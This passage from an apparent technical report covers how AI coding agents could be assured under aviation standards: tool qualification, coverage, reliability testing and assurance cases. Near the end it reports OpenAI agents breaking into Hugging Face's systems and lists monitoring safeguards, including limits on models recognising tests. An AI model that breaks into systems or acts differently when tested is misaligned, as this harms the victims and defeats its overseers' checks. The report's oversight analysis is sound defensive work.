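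At Levels A to C, an agent whose code nobody checks would need TQL-1, TQL-2 or TQL-3. Its decisions come from billions of weights that no engineer can trace to requirements. The vendor of a hosted model also withholds most of the training records an assessor would ask for. DO-178B, the edition before DO-178C, restricted qualification to deterministic tools.

TQL-5 looks more attainable because it doesn't require access to the tool's internals. A team could try to qualify a judge that compares the filter's code with the plan. They would naturally require the judge to report every mismatch, but a test with planted faults would probably show that it misses some. The judge might meet a weaker requirement, such as catching 80% of mismatches, but then somebody would have to look for the other 20%, so the qualification would save little work.

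A qualification also applies only to the configuration that the company tested. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a company can reuse a DO-330 qualification as it stands only if the tool's version, environment, operating requirements, life-cycle data and qualification level are all unchanged. If the tool has changed, the company must show through an impact analysis which of the old evidence still holds. The developer of a conventional tool can compare two versions of the source code and show, for example, that only an error message changed. Nobody can do this for two versions of a language model, so the company has to repeat all the tests when it switches to a new model.

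*A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) adds that a qualification covers one specific application and that the tool's user is fully responsible for it. The supplier can help by providing a kit of requirements, test reports and a list of error messages. A model vendor's benchmark results could go into such a kit, but they wouldn't show that the model writes this team's filter correctly.

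### Leaving the agent unqualified

The rule in section 12.2 also means that a tool needs no qualification if somebody verifies everything it produces. This suits agents well because it doesn't depend on how the tool works. The agent can write the filter differently every time, as long as each version goes through the same checks.

The team then has to trust the checks, which are programs it can realistically qualify. The Verification Contract already states the requirement for the benchmark search. The team would record the program's version and the file format, then test the search by planting questions at the start and end of a file, across a line break and among unusual characters. If the agent later starts compressing its files, the environment has changed and the team has to test the search again.

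*Streamlined Airborne Software Development for Large UAVs* (2025) describes a similar plan for large drone software. A code generator turns definitions of data interfaces into the code that passes messages to and from the flight functions. Checking this code by hand is slow and error-prone, so the developers want a program to match each generated section with the definition it came from. If that works, they plan to qualify the toolchain at TQL-5 and use the code in systems up to Level C. A generator whose output nobody checked would need TQL-3 for Level C, so the automated check could reduce the work considerably. However, the check relies on markup in the generator's own templates, so it may miss an error if a template puts the wrong value in a field and labels it as the right one.

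Umer found that short development cycles increased the verification effort on a flight-control project because the team had to repeat many activities in every cycle. An agent may revise its code several times an hour, so repeated verification is practical only if programs do most of the checking.

In the filtering experiment, a person still has to review the question, the plan and the explanation in the claim. DO-178C accepts human review as verification, so the agent can remain unqualified, but the team has to track which artifacts the agent wrote and which of those a person has reviewed. If reviewers run out of time and the team accepts some of the agent's work unread, the team is relying on the agent as if it were a qualified tool.

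### What coverage shows about code

*Structural coverage* measures which parts of a program the tests run. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition can change a decision's outcome by itself.

Suppose the controller starts the training if the deterministic checks pass (D) and either the judge accepts the dataset (J) or a person does (P). In code, the rule is `D and (J or P)`, and these four tests satisfy MC/DC:

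| Test | D | J | P | Training starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | True | False | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | True | Yes |
| 4 | False | True | False | No |

Tests 1 and 4 differ only in D, tests 1 and 2 only in J, and tests 2 and 3 only in P. The outcome changes within each pair, so each condition can affect it. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough. In general, *n* conditions need at least *n* + 1 tests.

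Full MC/DC coverage doesn't show that a program is correct. If the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote `(D and J) or P`, all four tests would still give the expected results and achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code, but a person could start the training with a dataset that had failed its checks. Changing test 4 to D false, J false and P true would expose the bug, and the new set of tests would still satisfy MC/DC for the correct rule.

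Coverage is more useful for finding gaps. DO-178C requires developers to derive tests from requirements, so if no test reaches a line of code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the line shouldn't be there.

Code coverage doesn't measure how thoroughly a language model has been tested, because the model's response to a prompt depends on its weights, which have no branches for a test to reach. The model produces each token by multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers, and it runs nearly the same code for every prompt. A single question about the weather could therefore cover most of the statements in the program without testing whether the model can design an experiment.

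In 2017, Pei and colleagues proposed a substitute called *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons that become active in at least one test. Harel-Canada and colleagues found in 2020 that raising neuron coverage did not make tests of image models better at finding errors. An inactive neuron also doesn't point to a missing requirement, because nobody writes requirements for individual neurons.

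Less critical software needs less of this evidence. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concludes that a machine-learning component can meet the DO-178C objectives for Level D, despite major incompatibilities between machine learning and traditional development. Level D doesn't require structural coverage, which removes one of the main obstacles.

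Coverage still works for the controller, the checks and the scripts that the agent writes. In the earlier example, the 212 unrated documents may have stayed in the dataset because their rating requests timed out. The test of the filter used 100 documents with known ratings, so it would never have triggered a timeout. If the script had a separate branch for timeouts, a coverage report would have listed that branch as unexecuted. The gate for the code could require a test or an explanation for every unexecuted line, which would take little effort.

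### Counting runs without a failure

A team could also ignore the inside of the agent and test it as a whole. If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this chance drops to 5% when

0.999ⁿ = 0.05, or n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

After about 3,000 failure-free runs, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The same claim requires about 4,700 runs if the test plan allows one failure, and about 6,300 if it allows two.

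In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. A common target in aviation is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same formula, a single machine would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, and a thousand copies would still need about 340 years. Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of combining several less reliable versions of a program. Calculating the combined reliability would require the versions to fail independently, and confirming that they do would take a similarly long test.

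Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what a clean record predicts. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that *n* clean runs are followed by another *m* is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 3,000 clean runs, the chance of another 3,000 is about 50%, and the chance of another 30,000 is 9%. Other evidence, such as a good development process, can justify somewhat more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini argued that it can't make up for testing that falls short by several orders of magnitude.

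Few experiments need a failure rate of one in a billion, so cost is the more relevant limit for agents. At ScientistTwo's average price, 2,995 complete runs would cost about $11.3 million. A narrow step is much easier to test. A person who needs a minute per document could label 3,000 documents in 50 hours, enough to test the model that rates them.

The figure of 3,000 also assumes that the team notices every failure. If its check finds only 80% of them, the same clean record supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 800. Without an oracle, the team would count a wrong conclusion as a success.

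The tests must also contain the same mix of tasks as the real work. Suppose an agent fails on 0.01% of data filters and 2% of physics problems. If 99% of the tests are filters and 1% are physics problems, its failure rate is 0.03%, and it has a 41% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If the team then uses it equally for both kinds of task, the failure rate rises to 1%.

A new model resets the count because the earlier runs tested a different system. The new model may well be better on average and still fail on tasks the old one handled. Changing the agent's prompt or tools raises the same problem, since either can alter what the agent does.

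It takes far fewer tests to establish a low rate of accepted faults if the agent works behind a gate. If the agent fails in fewer than 5% of runs and the gate misses fewer than 2% of the failures, then accepted faults occur in fewer than

0.05 × 0.02 = 1 in 1,000 runs.

The team can support these two figures with 59 clean runs and 149 planted faults. The gate has to catch every planted fault, and the faults must resemble real ones. Each figure has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is about 90%. The evidence about the gate can still apply after the model changes, as long as the new model makes similar mistakes.

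### An assurance case for one claim

An *assurance case* explains why evidence such as test results and hashes is enough to support a claim. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. An assurance case about safety is a *safety case*. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adopts the common format, in which a claim is a statement that can be true or false, evidence establishes facts, and an argument connects the evidence to the claim.

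Here is a short assurance case for an invented result of the filtering experiment. The main claim is that keeping only the documents with high quality ratings raises the small model's average score on this benchmark above 70.0%. The argument is that this claim holds if all four subclaims are true. A *defeater* is a reason why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Defeater | Status |
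|---|---|---|---|
| The filtered data contain no benchmark questions | The search found no matches in the data and found all 50 planted questions in a test copy | The search would miss a paraphrased question | Open |
| The experiment followed the approved plan | Hashes match, and a separate program got the same score | The plan may not say what to do with unrated documents | Answered: the repaired dataset contains none |
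| The gain is larger than seed noise can explain | Five fresh seeds averaged 71.1%, above the pass mark of 70.6% | The agent picked this filter from ten | Answered: the fresh scores played no part in the choice |
| The gain comes from keeping highly rated documents | Removing the same number of documents at random gave 70.1% | The ratings may favor documents formatted like the benchmark | Open |

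Yu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of defeater. An *undercutting* defeater weakens the link between the evidence and the claim. For example, the possibility of paraphrased questions casts doubt on the search without showing that the data contain any. A *rebutting* defeater is a counterargument with its own support, such as another team's careful but failed attempt to reproduce the gain.

The gate should not accept the case as it stands, because two defeaters are still open. The team could look for paraphrases and test the effect of formatting, or narrow the claim to a rise in score to which paraphrases or formatting may have contributed.

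As with Goal-Autopilot's proof, the four subclaims could all be true and the main claim still false if the list leaves something out. Writing the argument down doesn't fix this, but a reviewer can then see which assumption to question.

Lee and colleagues consider AI systems a poor fit for traditional safety cases, which assume that engineers can identify a system's hazards in advance. Developers discover many of a language model's abilities only after training. An outside company may also change the model without notice, so nobody can freeze the configuration that the case describes.

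These objections matter much less if the assurance case is about one finished result, because the dataset, log and scores won't change when the vendor releases a new model. A case for trusting the agent with all future data filters would lose much of its evidence when the model changed.

An assurance case for an experiment also has to be short enough to read. According to Yu and colleagues, the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to almost 400 other documents. A page or two should be enough for the filtering experiment, since the controller already stores the underlying evidence.

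### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who conducted the N-version experiment with John Knight, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather have them look for ways it could be unsafe.

The standard example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. He concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire hazard.

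Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would concentrate on what could go wrong. Other defenders of the method have added counterarguments to it. The Goal Structuring Notation, the most widely used way of drawing assurance cases, now includes symbols for challenges and for the parts of an argument that they defeat.

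Another safeguard is review by a second party. Yu and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the developer prepares the assurance case and a certification authority decides whether to accept it. But the authority's reviewers often know less about the system than its developers do, and when the case is several hundred pages long, they may check its presentation more than its argument.

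These replies are reasonable, but they help only if somebody seriously looks for defeaters. An agent should not do this for its own work, because a language model can write a fluent argument for almost any conclusion, and a weak case may look as polished as a strong one. It is better for a separate verifier to list defeaters from the claim and the raw evidence before it reads the agent's argument. The agent then answers each one with evidence, and a person decides whether the answers are good enough.

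Models can probably do part of this job, as the reviewing agent did in the test by Kirgis and colleagues. Yu and colleagues had four language models review assurance cases and concluded that they were useful assistants, with DeepSeek-R1 the best. The models sometimes invented problems or gave comments too general to act on, so humans still had to refine the models' reviews. All four models are now old, and newer ones may review better.

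### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal to use this method for the most capable AI systems, argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. That claim is much broader than one about a data filter. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and a general-purpose model can be deployed in many.

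OpenAI has since adopted the idea in part. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls it an aspiration for this documentation to amount to a safety case. It acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability.

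Several of the proposed safeguards resemble the gates in this report's filtering experiment. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them and setting thresholds that block progress if models recognize too often that they are being tested. Live monitoring should automatically pause a run before it does harm. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers should review each case and that any one of them could veto the run. Those in charge of the run would also be accountable for the case in their performance reviews.

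The veto makes the review binding, but all the named reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model, so they would lack the managerial and financial independence that IEEE 1012 describes. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside the company or by customers.

On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decisions. OpenAI says the requirements slow its releases. Outsiders would have to read the cases, including any open defeaters, to judge how rigorous they are.

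Even a very good safety case for a model would do little to help the team in the filtering experiment support its own claim, because a model that is safe to train and deploy can still misread a plan or pick the wrong column in a data file.

### Where standards bodies and regulators stand

Aviation has no finished set of rules for machine learning yet. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in the US and Europe, formed a joint committee in 2019 to develop one. Its main standard, ARP6983/ED-324, covers aircraft systems and equipment that contain machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) presented slides with a target publication date of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* listed the standard as a draft due on December 31, 2026. A team should check whether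 a final version is out before relying on the draft.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is further along with regulation, but its rules are not final either. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the proposal, published in November 2025, covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them. It leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. The comment period closed in March, but EASA had not published its responses when Ryan (2026) reported on the proposal in September in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

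EASA also publishes technical guidance that goes beyond its proposed rules. In June 2026, it released a draft of its latest concept paper for ten weeks of comments. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) still listed the paper as a proposed issue at a September conference.

The 2024 AI safety roadmap from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn. The first kind is easier to assure because the system in service is the one that passed the tests. In July 2026, *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, described the FAA and EASA as still developing guidance on adapting existing standards to AI.

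Outside aviation, ISO and IEC publish many international standards on *functional safety*, which concerns systems that have to work correctly to prevent harm, such as a machine's emergency stop. Their 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, treats AI inside a safety function separately from AI that engineers use only as a development tool. It also sorts AI technologies by whether existing standards, or at least known methods, can show that they are safe enough. In 2025, ISO and IEC were still preparing TS 22440, a three-part specification intended to turn this guidance into requirements, so a team that wants to cite it should check which parts have been published.

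Most of this work concerns AI inside a product. But a language model that helps engineers write aircraft software is a tool, and the existing rules for tools apply to it. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* lists DO-330, the tool qualification standard, along with DO-178C. A company can therefore use a language model to write code without waiting for a new standard, provided it verifies the code as thoroughly as DO-178C requires.
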